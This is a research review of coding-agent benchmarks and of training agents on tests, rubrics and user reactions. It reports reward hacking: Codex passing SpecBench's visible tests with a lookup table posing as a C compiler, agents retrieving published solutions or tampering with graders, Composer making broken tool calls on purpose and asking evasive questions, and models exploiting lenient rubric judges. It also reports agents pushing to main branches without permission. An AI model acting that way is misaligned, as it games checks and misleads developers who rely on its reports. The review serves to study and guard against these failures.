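This method probably overstates the share of failures due to requirements. It assigns each failure to the earliest mistake, so if an agent misses a requirement and then writes faulty code, the failure counts only under requirements. Some of the implicit points may also be incidental choices in the accepted change, like the function names in SWE-bench's hidden tests.

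### Missing rules and missing names

Some of the information that agents lack in these benchmarks has little to do with what the owner wants. In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models build whole applications from short requests. For a library that hides messages in other files, GPT-5.2 passed 17% of the tests when given only the request, and 67% when also told which modules and entry points the tests would use. Most of the failures with the request alone came from mismatched names. This result covers only one model on one task, but the same problem can affect any benchmark whose tests require a particular interface. *SWE-Clar* tells its agents to ask how the client will run the program and what input and output to expect, so some of the improvement from asking questions must come from answers about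 the interface.

*LLM-Assisted Repository-Level Generation with Structured Spec-Driven Engineering* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of specifying business logic. Five models wrote the code that applies the business rules in three existing systems, and the code was checked with 119 to 134 tests per system. The models received the rules either as ordinary text containing all the essential requirements or as *Gherkin scenarios*, which are structured examples such as "Given a late fee of $35, when an advisor reverses it, then the client receives $35."

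In some runs the models also received a description of the existing code they had to work with, either a *domain model* (the kinds of records in the system and how they relate) or the *signatures* of the existing functions (their names and parameters). The table shows the average share of tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed over ten attempts with one of the study's two modelling tools.

| Specification | Symboleo | CheECSEManager | MeetingGroups |
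|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.0% | 43.5% | 81.6% |
| Text and domain model | 79.9% | 73.0% | 82.2% |
| Text and signatures | 79.9% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Scenarios and domain model | 99.1% | 25.7% | 83.4% |
| Scenarios and signatures | 79.9% | 79.2% | 84.6% |

For two of the systems, complete rules in plain text weren't enough because the text omitted the names of existing functions, so the model had to guess them. Calls to functions that don't exist caused 49% of all errors in the study, and wrong data types caused another 20%. Only 11.5% came from failing to enforce a stated rule.

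Scenarios had an advantage in this comparison because each test corresponded to one scenario. Even so, the average pass rate across all models and systems was 6.8 points lower with scenarios than with text when both came with a description of the code. The study therefore offers little evidence that rewriting complete rules as scenarios helps a model follow them. Scenarios may still help an owner notice a missing rule, but the study didn't test this.

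The models also had only one attempt and couldn't run their code. A coding agent that called a missing function would get an error right away and could look up the right name, but it would get no error for leaving out a supervisor's approval.

Examples that an agent can run also help it check its work. In *ICAE-Bench*, an agent can obtain sample inputs and outputs by asking for them. When Peng and colleagues put the same samples in the agent's workspace as test files, GLM-5.1's score on the small tasks rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. It uncovered slightly fewer hidden requirements than before, so additional information doesn't explain the improvement. With the files, the agent could test its code after every change, and it also did better on tests that weren't among the samples.

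### When agents ask

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested agents on a version of SWE-bench Verified whose issues lack important details. They divided the work between one agent that edited the code and another that followed its progress and decided when something was unclear enough to ask about. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could ask questions.

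A blog article about OpenAI's Codex, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), gives further figures from the revised study. Sonnet solved 54.8% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions and 70.4% when it had the complete issue. The two-agent system therefore made up almost all of that difference.

It asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, about three each time. Of the tasks where it asked nothing, it solved 76.9%, almost the same as the agent that couldn't ask (77.6%), so it seems to have recognised which tasks it could do without help. Kimi K2.6 also scored 69.4%, but it asked on 87% of the tasks, nearly nine questions each time, so an owner would have to answer many more questions for the same score.

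With Sonnet, the two-agent system also asked its questions earlier, with 42% early in the work and 43% in the middle. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it may already have written code based on a wrong guess.

In *SWE-Clar*, asking questions during the work made the results worse. When the two inexpensive models could alternate between coding and asking, Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Both models also gave worse answers when tested on what the client wanted. *SWE-Clar* suggests that they confused old assumptions with new answers. Edwards and Schuster's agents were fixing small problems in existing projects, so they had less to revise after each answer. They also used a stronger model and a separate agent to decide when to ask.

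The agents in *SWE-Clar* could ask any number of questions, but they stopped early. By then, the client in a typical conversation had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. An agent can't tell how many requirements it hasn't heard about, and it can't easily ask about a rule it has no reason to suspect. Sion and April's models missed the question about administrators' access in the same way.

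Allowing more questions doesn't solve this. In *ICAE-Bench*, GLM-5.1 scored 22.9% when allowed 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. It kept uncovering more requirements as the limit rose, but more of its questions also went unanswered, and the extra answers didn't improve the program.

Agents can discover some unstated requirements by inspecting their environment. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this outside programming with 205 simulated tasks based on iPhone actions. A user who says "Delete old documents to free up space" doesn't want to lose files that have no backup, and the agent can check for backups before deleting anything. The best of 16 models met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. That figure doesn't estimate performance on everyday requests, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed.

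### Owners without a finished list

Somebody has already decided what all these simulated users want, an advantage many real owners don't have. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* (2025), an earlier benchmark, also holds the full specification. The shop owner may never have thought about whether the coupon comes before the member discount. If an agent asks her, she might answer quickly and change her mind when she sees the total.

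For some rules, the simulated user's advantage of having a finished list is harmless. The firm's policy on fee reversals existed before anyone asked for the new screen, so a compliance officer can answer questions about it in much the same way. Owners are more likely to realize late what they want when the feature is new or when they have to judge how it looks and feels. This happened with the students' grading report, which had unwanted checkboxes.

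*SWE-Clar* uses conversations with real clients and records when each requirement missing from the first request came up. On average, 69% of these requirements appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, measured from the first message to the last, so early questions could have uncovered most of them. The rest came later, and the timing doesn't show whether those clients had just discovered what they wanted or had known all along and hadn't mentioned it.

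The tasks contain less of this uncertainty than the conversations did. When a client changed a requirement, the researchers kept only the final version, so an agent in the benchmark never has to handle a change. The researchers also excluded design work that was hard to grade objectively.

In the international NaPiRE surveys of software companies (short for "Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering"), incomplete or hidden requirements are among the problems that practitioners report most often. This category includes both rules that a customer knew but never mentioned and rules that nobody had thought of. The finding supports the case for asking questions, but it doesn't show how often the customer would have had an answer.

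Real owners also make mistakes when they know the answer. Even the simulated client in *SWE-Clar*, which had the complete requirements, wrote about 300 wrong drafts among 4,418 replies. A second model reviewed the drafts and corrected most of the wrong ones before the agent saw them, but few shop owners have anyone to check their answers.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that many requirements become clear only when people see a working version. Their benchmark, *Asuka-Bench*, therefore includes feedback on a finished website. An agent first builds the site from a request, such as a shop with a product list, a shopping cart and user accounts. A second AI agent operates the site in a browser and checks it against hidden criteria, for example that customers can't order a product that is out of stock. A model turns the failures into feedback, and the first agent revises the site.

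Starting from a vague request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 56% of the weighted criteria in the first round, 82% in the second, 89% in the third and all of them by the eighth. With the complete requirements but only one round, it met 68%. Feedback on a working site can make up for a vague request, although the extra rounds also gave the model more chances to fix ordinary bugs.

The study doesn't test the claim that owners discover requirements by seeing the result, because its simulated user works through a fixed list written before the first site existed. Reaching 100% is possible only because that list never changes. A real owner might also overlook a fault that the browser agent reports every time, such as an error that appears only when a customer orders more items than are in stock.

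SWE-Together, another benchmark that *SWE-Clar* describes, takes its tasks from recorded coding sessions with real users, which can include requests they made only after seeing part of the result. A simulated user gives the new agent feedback based on what the real user asked for. But the real user was reacting to the program built in her session, and the new agent will build a different one. If she complained that the refund button was hidden and the new program shows it, her complaint no longer applies. The recording also can't show what she would have disliked about the new program.

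## Training agents on tests and rubrics

A faulty check gives a benchmark a wrong score. If developers train an agent on the same check, the fault also affects what the agent learns. The effect is easy to calculate for a common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the agent attempts one task several times and the training program compares the attempts with each other. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, define the *advantage* of an attempt i with reward Rᵢ as

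Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero. Training makes the steps of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage has a stronger effect, up to a limit.

Suppose the shop owner wants the member discount applied before the coupon, so the basket of three costs 40.97. An agent writes the checkout eight times. Two attempts charge 40.97, and four take off the coupon first and charge 42.47. The other two let the price fall below zero when the coupon is worth more than the basket. If the reward is 1 for satisfying the general price properties and 0 otherwise, six attempts earn 1. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each of the six has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58, and each of the other two has −0.75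 / 0.433 = −1.73. The table compares this with a check that accepts only the two intended programs.

| Attempts | Advantage, rewarding the properties | Advantage, rewarding only the intended price |
|---|---|---|
| Two that charge 40.97 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| Four that charge 42.47 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Two that allow negative prices | −1.73 | −0.58 |

Training on the properties makes negative prices much less likely, but it reinforces each of the four wrong programs as strongly as each of the two right ones. Learning can also stop while the agent is still wrong most of the time. Once all eight attempts satisfy the properties, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero, even if six of the attempts charge 42.47.

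The better check can be a single test that expects 40.97 for this basket. It separates the four wrong programs from the right ones, but somebody has to get that number from the owner. If a developer adds a test that expects 42.47 because an accepted solution charged that, only the four wrong attempts pass. Each of those four then gets an advantage of +1.00, while each of the two right ones gets −1.00. Overly strict hidden tests like those in SWE-bench also penalize correct solutions when developers use them as rewards.

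### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

Agents can also pass tests without meeting the written requirements they were given. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 systems-programming tasks. The reference solutions range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

Each task has a full specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the first set, which checks features separately. The second set is held out and combines them. In the database task, for example, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a held-out test does all three in a single query. The specification already requires such combinations, so a program that follows it should pass both sets. The researchers measure the difference:

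gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

In the study, an outer program repeatedly asked an agent to improve its code. In two of the three set-ups, the program used the visible tests to decide which version to keep. The study didn't train any models, but keeping the higher-scoring versions favors code that does well on those tests, much as training does.

Agents almost always came close to full marks on the visible tests, but the gaps grew with the length of the task. The largest gap was 21 points when the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points when it had more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap across runs rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. Length predicted the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), and stronger models had smaller gaps.

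One of the largest gaps between visible and held-out test scores came from the task of writing a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The outer program selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

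Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving the goal behind it. But some of these agents may have tried to combine the features and found it too hard. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible set, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9, so that agent had mainly lacked feedback. But the C compiler's gap grew by 25 points, and several others barely changed.

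Tests can also leave out a whole kind of requirement. Zhao and colleagues examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using more than 900 established test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most failures came from invalid programs that it compiled without reporting an error, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The established tests were all valid programs, so they didn't check whether the compiler rejects invalid ones. A test suite for fee reversals would have the same weakness if it included only fees that qualify.

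Every SpecBench task has a full specification, so the benchmark measures how agents exploit tests when the intent is stated. Nobody could write held-out tests for the two-line coupon request without first asking the owner. Without those tests, an agent could miss the owner's intent just as badly and no gap in test scores would appear.

### Shortcuts that raise the reward

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team, examines shortcuts that agents take on training tasks. The team reviewed one model's attempts to fix issues in real software projects. In 4.3% of the attempts, the agent retrieved material containing the published solution. These attempts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Training reinforces behavior that scores above average, so it would make this shortcut more common. Attempts that tampered with the grading program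 passed only 41.5% of the time, so on average training would discourage tampering.

The team then used an AI judge to filter out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and monitored the agent's steps for shortcuts. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved through a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If these two shares make up the pass rate, the pass rate fell from about 69% to 61% even though the agent became much better at solving tasks without shortcuts.

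### Rewards based on written criteria

A rubric can cover requirements that are hard to test. A model grades each attempt by marking every criterion as met (s = 1) or not met (s = 0), and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

S = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose a rubric for the fee reversal gives a weight of 3 to updating the ledger, 3 to requiring a supervisor's approval above $25, and 1 to leaving other screens unchanged. A change that lacks only the approval step gets partial credit of 4/7, or 0.57, whereas a test would only pass or fail it. The approval rule isn't in the ticket, so the rubric's author must have learned it somewhere else.

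In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the project as it stood before the fix and write a rubric. The rubric covered four areas: which files the change should touch, what the issue asks for, whether the change damages anything else (by weakening tests, for example), and how the program should behave when it runs. GPT-5 then graded each attempt without running the code.

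The model writes more specific criteria when it can read the project's code. Without access, it wrote items such as changing "the kbd role implementation file", whereas with access it named the class and the file. Reading the code could also reveal some unstated requirements, such as a permission check that all the existing refund screens share, but not a $50 limit that only a former product owner remembers.

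Raghavendra and colleagues used these rubrics only to choose the best of 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. With attempts by Qwen3-32B, the chosen changes solved 40.6% of the tasks, compared with 37.1% for the best competing method and 22.6% for a random choice. With a stronger coding model, they solved 54.2%, compared with 50.2% for the best competing method. The researchers leave the use of rubrics as training rewards to future work and name reward hacking as one of the difficulties.

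Han and colleagues trained on rubrics in SWE-TRACE. A model writes criteria for each task based on the issue, the code and other task data. Most concern how the agent works: whether it looks in the right files and functions, makes the right kind of edit, avoids repeating failed checks and stays within a reasonable number of steps. A separate reward model learns to score attempts against the criteria by comparing pairs of attempts. The final reward combines this score with the test result.

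Compared with training on tests alone, this raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 36.2% to 38.9% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 61.1% to 63.5% for one with 30 billion. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens. For the training tasks, a model had inserted bugs into code covered by existing tests in 77 projects. The agent therefore had to restore behaviour that a test already checked, rather than meet a requirement nobody had written down.

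*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four human-written criteria for every task: follow the recommended workflow, gather useful information, plan from what is already known, and avoid errors. These criteria do not cover what a particular owner wants. At intervals during an attempt, a model compares several possible continuations against the criteria and picks one. The model also sees the accepted solution, so it may favour that solution's incidental choices.

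The researchers trained the model further on attempts that passed the tests, without reinforcement learning. The trained model solved up to 42.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.6% for a model trained on passing attempts collected without the criteria. With a stronger starting model, the results were 50.6% and 46.8%.

### A reward model that runs no tests

A reward model can also score attempts without written criteria. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains one to predict whether a complete attempt solves the issue, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The model runs no tests when scoring, but it was trained on attempts labelled by whether they had passed tests.

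Two early versions of the reward model were about equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they were used as rewards, one produced steady improvement, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed. To pick the best attempt, a reward model only has to rank it first, but training uses the scores of all the attempts, so the model must separate good from bad throughout the range. Its scores must also be *calibrated*, so that about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9, for example, are correct. Raghavendra and colleagues' gains from using rubrics to choose among attempts are therefore weak evidence that the same rubrics would work as rewards.

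Shum and colleagues got the best results by adding the final version's score to the test result. The agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when trained on tests alone. On a separate set of command-line tasks, an agent trained with a poorly calibrated reward model solved 15.0%, half as many as the agent trained on tests.

### What the gains measure

The table compares the four studies. The first row compares rubrics with the best competing way of choosing an attempt, and the other rows compare each study's method with one that used only tests.

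| Study | Source of the criteria | Use of the scores | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | A model that explores the project | Choosing one of 16 attempts | 37.1% → 40.6%; 50.2% → 54.2% |
| Han and colleagues | A model that reads the issue, code and task data | Reward, combined with tests | 36.2% → 38.9%; 61.1% → 63.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | The researchers | Selecting training examples | 36.6% → 42.6%; 46.8% → 50.6% |
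| Shum and colleagues | None written; learned from test results | Reward, combined with tests | 51.8% → 54.8% |

For all four methods, a task counts as solved if the agent's change passes the hidden tests, so the gains can't show that agents got better at meeting unstated requirements. An agent that started adding permission checks no test covers would get the same score. Some of the gain might come from agents guessing the tests' unstated details more often, since three of the four methods learned from test results or let the judge see the accepted solution.

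The most relevant evidence is an audit by Raghavendra and colleagues of changes that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 rated 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, most often because the change missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46% included demands for one particular fix and criteria that contradicted the issue. This suggests that rubrics can reveal some faults that tests miss, but the ratings came from a model guided by the hidden tests and the accepted solution, with no maintainer or owner involved.

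*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal score more clearly. It estimates how many of a task's requirements a change meets, using the requirements and weights that a maintainer who knows the project would set. In the study, a model wrote the rubrics, again without a maintainer setting the requirements or weights. The researchers had tuned the model's instructions to agree with test results.

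On 7,291 changes from fifteen systems, the rubrics agreed with the tests fairly well. Given one passing and one failing change for the same task, the passing one scored higher about 83% of the time. Gerek and colleagues say this agreement doesn't establish whether a change meets requirements that the tests don't cover. Researchers would need people like METR's maintainers to review the changes for that.

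### Models that learn to satisfy the grader

Training can also teach a model to exploit the grader that scores its answers against a rubric. The clearest measurements of this come from medical and scientific questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on these questions using rubric scores from another model. Three stronger models graded some of the same answers, but their grades didn't affect the training.

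With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. On medical questions, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to mark as met early in training, weighted by importance, and 65% by the end. On scientific questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

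Both training judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed points that the answers never made, or accepted something on the same topic in place of what the criterion required. Judges could make similar mistakes with code. If a criterion requires the program to get a supervisor's approval and record it for the auditors, a lenient judge might accept a change that only adds an "approved_by" field.

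Even a perfect judge would be grading with an incomplete rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports results for a model trained with the better judge. Strong models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but strong models that compared the answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and these were less accurate and less relevant.

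A rubric for business code could fail in the same way. Owners tend to list the features they want and seldom think to write down restrictions, such as that an advisor must not see other advisors' clients. Training on such a list would reward an agent for adding the features even if it let every advisor see every client.

Web pages provide some evidence closer to business software. The Qwen team found that rubric judges that only read a page's source code can be exploited with longer output. A judge that operates the page in a browser resists this better because it grades what the page does. For the fee reversal, such a judge could try to refund $5,000 without approval, provided that its rubric included the requirement that this fail.

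Other researchers are trying to make rubric training harder to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the judge known biases to see when a model starts to exploit them and to test ways of detecting the exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

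Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require stronger judges. They showed the model the rubric, let it answer, and measured how likely it would be to give those answers without the rubric. With the weak judge, this measure stopped improving midway through training, close to the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked, so developers could stop training there.

### Properties as a veto

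In a weighted rubric, an attempt can make up for a serious fault by doing well elsewhere. A checkout that sometimes charges a negative price might score 0.9 because it meets every other criterion. Developers could prevent this by giving a score of zero to any attempt that fails a property test, then using a rubric or reward model to rank the rest. A property test runs the program, so an agent can't pass it with a persuasive comment in the code, and a well-chosen property never rejects a correct program.

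SWE-TRACE's reward has this structure, but with tests in place of properties. If s is the rubric score and γ is a number between ½ and 1, the reward is

(1 − γ)s for an attempt that fails the tests

γ + (1 − γ)s for an attempt that passes

With γ = 0.6, a failing attempt gets at most 0.4 and a passing one at least 0.6, so a passing attempt always ranks higher, regardless of rubric scores.

Suppose developers replace the tests with the price properties and train on the eight checkouts again. The rubric gives 0.9 to the two that charge 40.97, 0.5 to the four that charge 42.47, and 0.3 to the two that allow negative prices. Their rewards are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.12, and their advantages are +0.89, +0.40 and −1.70. The correct checkouts now have a larger advantage than the four that charge 42.47, but training still reinforces those four because the two that allow negative prices pull the average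 reward below 0.80.

This changes once all the attempts satisfy the properties. If two of the eight charge 40.97 and six charge 42.47, with the same rubric scores as before, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, as with the perfect check. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a small difference in rubric scores into a strong signal, even when the difference is meaningless. If the judge doesn't distinguish the right price from the wrong one but gives 0.52 instead of 0.50 to two attempts with longer comments, those two get +1.73. The veto removes the obvious failures early in training. After that, the outcome depends on whether the rubric contains the owner's rule about the coupon.

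A false property does far more harm as a veto than as one criterion among many. A shop that gives 10% off orders of 50.00 or more intentionally violates the property "buying more never costs less". As a veto, that property would give every correct checkout a reward of zero, whatever its rubric score, while as a criterion with a small weight it would deduct only a few points. A veto therefore suits rules that the owner has confirmed or that nearly every owner wants, such as marking an order as paid only if the shop has received the full amount. FrontierCode's blocking criteria meet this standard because a maintainer writes them for each task.

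Researchers have tested the general idea of a veto, using tests to decide whether other rewards count. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers up to December 2025, recommends filtering for correctness by running the code where possible, then adding other rewards. It describes one method, Posterior-GRPO, that rewards good reasoning only if the program passes its tests. The studies by Han and colleagues and by Shum and colleagues found that similar combinations raised scores on further tests by two to three points.

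No one seems to have published a study that trains agents on business code using properties as the veto. The survey sorts rewards into five types, and general properties aren't one of them. A convincing experiment would train one agent on a rubric and another on the same rubric plus the veto. It would then compare how often each met requirements that real owners had confirmed but left out of their requests.

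## Training agents on what users do with the code

People who leave a requirement out of a request may still react when the code breaks it. A developer at the financial-services firm might see the new screen refund $5,000 without approval, delete the code and tell the agent to try again. The agent's maker could record that reaction and use it as a reward, without anyone having to write the approval rule into a test or rubric.

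This works only if the person at the keyboard knows the rule, and a developer may not.

### How Cursor trains Composer

Cursor makes a code editor whose built-in coding agent can run on the company's own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, published in March 2026, describes how the company trains the model on live use:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
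2. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. Cursor trains the model further on these rewards.
4. The new version runs through a set of benchmarks, including Cursor's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users and the cycle starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions a day. The speed matters because training works best *on-policy*, when the rewarded behaviour comes from the version being trained. With data from older versions, training is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

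Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula for the reward, but they say that part of it depends on the edits Composer makes. When they tested an improved Composer 1.5 against the earlier version on live users, agents' edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and users waited 10.3% less for responses. They give no baselines. If users had been dissatisfied with 20% of responses, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to about 19.4%. None of the three figures measures whether the code is correct.

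Cursor first used the method on Tab, its model for suggesting edits as a developer types. Cursor reports that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about the same number of suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of the method with a simple reward. A suggestion counts as accepted if the developer presses Tab within ten seconds, and as rejected otherwise. A developer can read a line of code in that time, but can't find out whether the shop rounds tax per item or per order.

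### Two ways Composer gamed the reward

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail the task. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call avoids the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

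Composer's other trick, which is more relevant to unstated requirements, was learning to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't noticed the fall and changed the reward. But a clarifying question is the right response to the two-line coupon request, and the reward couldn't reliably distinguish useful questions from evasive ones, so correcting too far would teach the agent to guess.

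Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because users complain when they don't get what they need, whereas a benchmark just records a higher score. That is plausible for broken calls and needless questions, which annoy people immediately. But if a checkout looks finished and charges the wrong price, users may not complain until much later.

A user's reaction also comes after many steps and doesn't show which one went wrong. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added written feedback at the point of the mistake, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a reminder of the available tools and trains the model towards what it would have done with the reminder.

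### A critic trained on merges and surviving code

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the group behind OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, used outcomes that take longer to arrive. They trained a *critic*, a model that reads a record of an agent's work and predicts whether the agent succeeded. They divided 38,241 real conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent said it was finished.

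The two outcomes are whether the project merged the pull request that the segment contributed to, and *code survival*, the share of the segment's added or changed lines that remain in the final merged version. If the agent writes 40 lines and the user replaces 10 of them before merging, survival is 0.75. Survival gives credit more precisely because a pull request can combine several conversations with the user's own repairs, and every part counts as a success if the request is merged.

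Only 6% of the segments had a merge outcome and 4% had a survival figure. To learn from the rest, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 label every segment on 24 rubric features without seeing the outcome. Thirteen concern the agent's mistakes, such as misunderstanding the user or skipping tests. Most of the others describe the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo the work. The critic learns to predict these labels for all segments, and the outcome where there is one. Learning the signs of failure from the 96% of segments without a survival figure can then improve its predictions of survival.

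The table shows how well different critics ranked real segments they hadn't seen. Each figure is the chance that the critic scores a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Outcome to predict | Trained on benchmark attempts only | Real outcomes, no rubric labels | Real outcomes and rubric labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Code survival | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

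Critics trained only on test results predicted what users would keep no better than chance. This is the best evidence here that users' decisions contain information that tests don't. The rubric labels improved predictions of survival but worsened predictions of merging. Even the 0.69 depended on counting a segment as successful only if all its code survived, and two other ways of using the same survival figures gave 0.54 and 0.51.

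The rubric labels helped more when the critic chose among eight attempts at a SWE-bench Verified task. On the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, its choices passed 73.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a critic without them and 57.9% for a random choice. Over all 500 tasks, the gain over a random choice was just under five percentage points. Accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5 worked about as well and needed only 1.35 attempts on average.

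Wang and colleagues also used the critic to select training examples, though not as a reward in reinforcement learning. Training on the critic's selection raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 46.6% to 47.8%, a difference of six tasks. Training instead on the same number of segments whose code had actually survived raised it to 50.4%.

Rewarding real outcomes can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. Segments in which the agent took risky steps without permission were 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than other segments, and those with features nobody had requested were 4 points more likely. The rubric's examples of risky steps include pushing code straight to the project's main branch, which might help the code get into the project. These are only correlations, but a reward based on outcomes would not discourage such steps.

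### Code that users accept without checking

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 36 people completed Python tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases because they ran only generic checks. Applying a coupon in the wrong order is an example of a silent defect.

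Checking also seems to have become rarer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. As AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The merge rate barely changed, so merges had less human judgement behind them than before. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review.

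A reward for code that users keep could favour code they haven't read. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. When the agent wrote practically all the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived into commits, compared with 55.9% when developers wrote some of the code themselves. But an automatic scanner found that the agent-written commits introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, about three times the 0.15 in commits that developers helped write. The agent's code may have survived more often because it was better targeted or because developers checked it less, and the higher vulnerability rate makes the second explanation more plausible.

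These users still interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns. Their objections provide a lot of information about what they wanted, but only about the faults they noticed.

### Errors that surface after the reward

Suppose an agent writes a checkout that always rounds tax down. The developer tries two orders, sees sensible totals and keeps the code. Three months later, an accountant finds that the shop has undercharged thousands of customers by a cent each. Cursor says Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so training would already have rewarded the mistake. The OpenHands measure of survival would miss it too, because it only follows code up to the merge.

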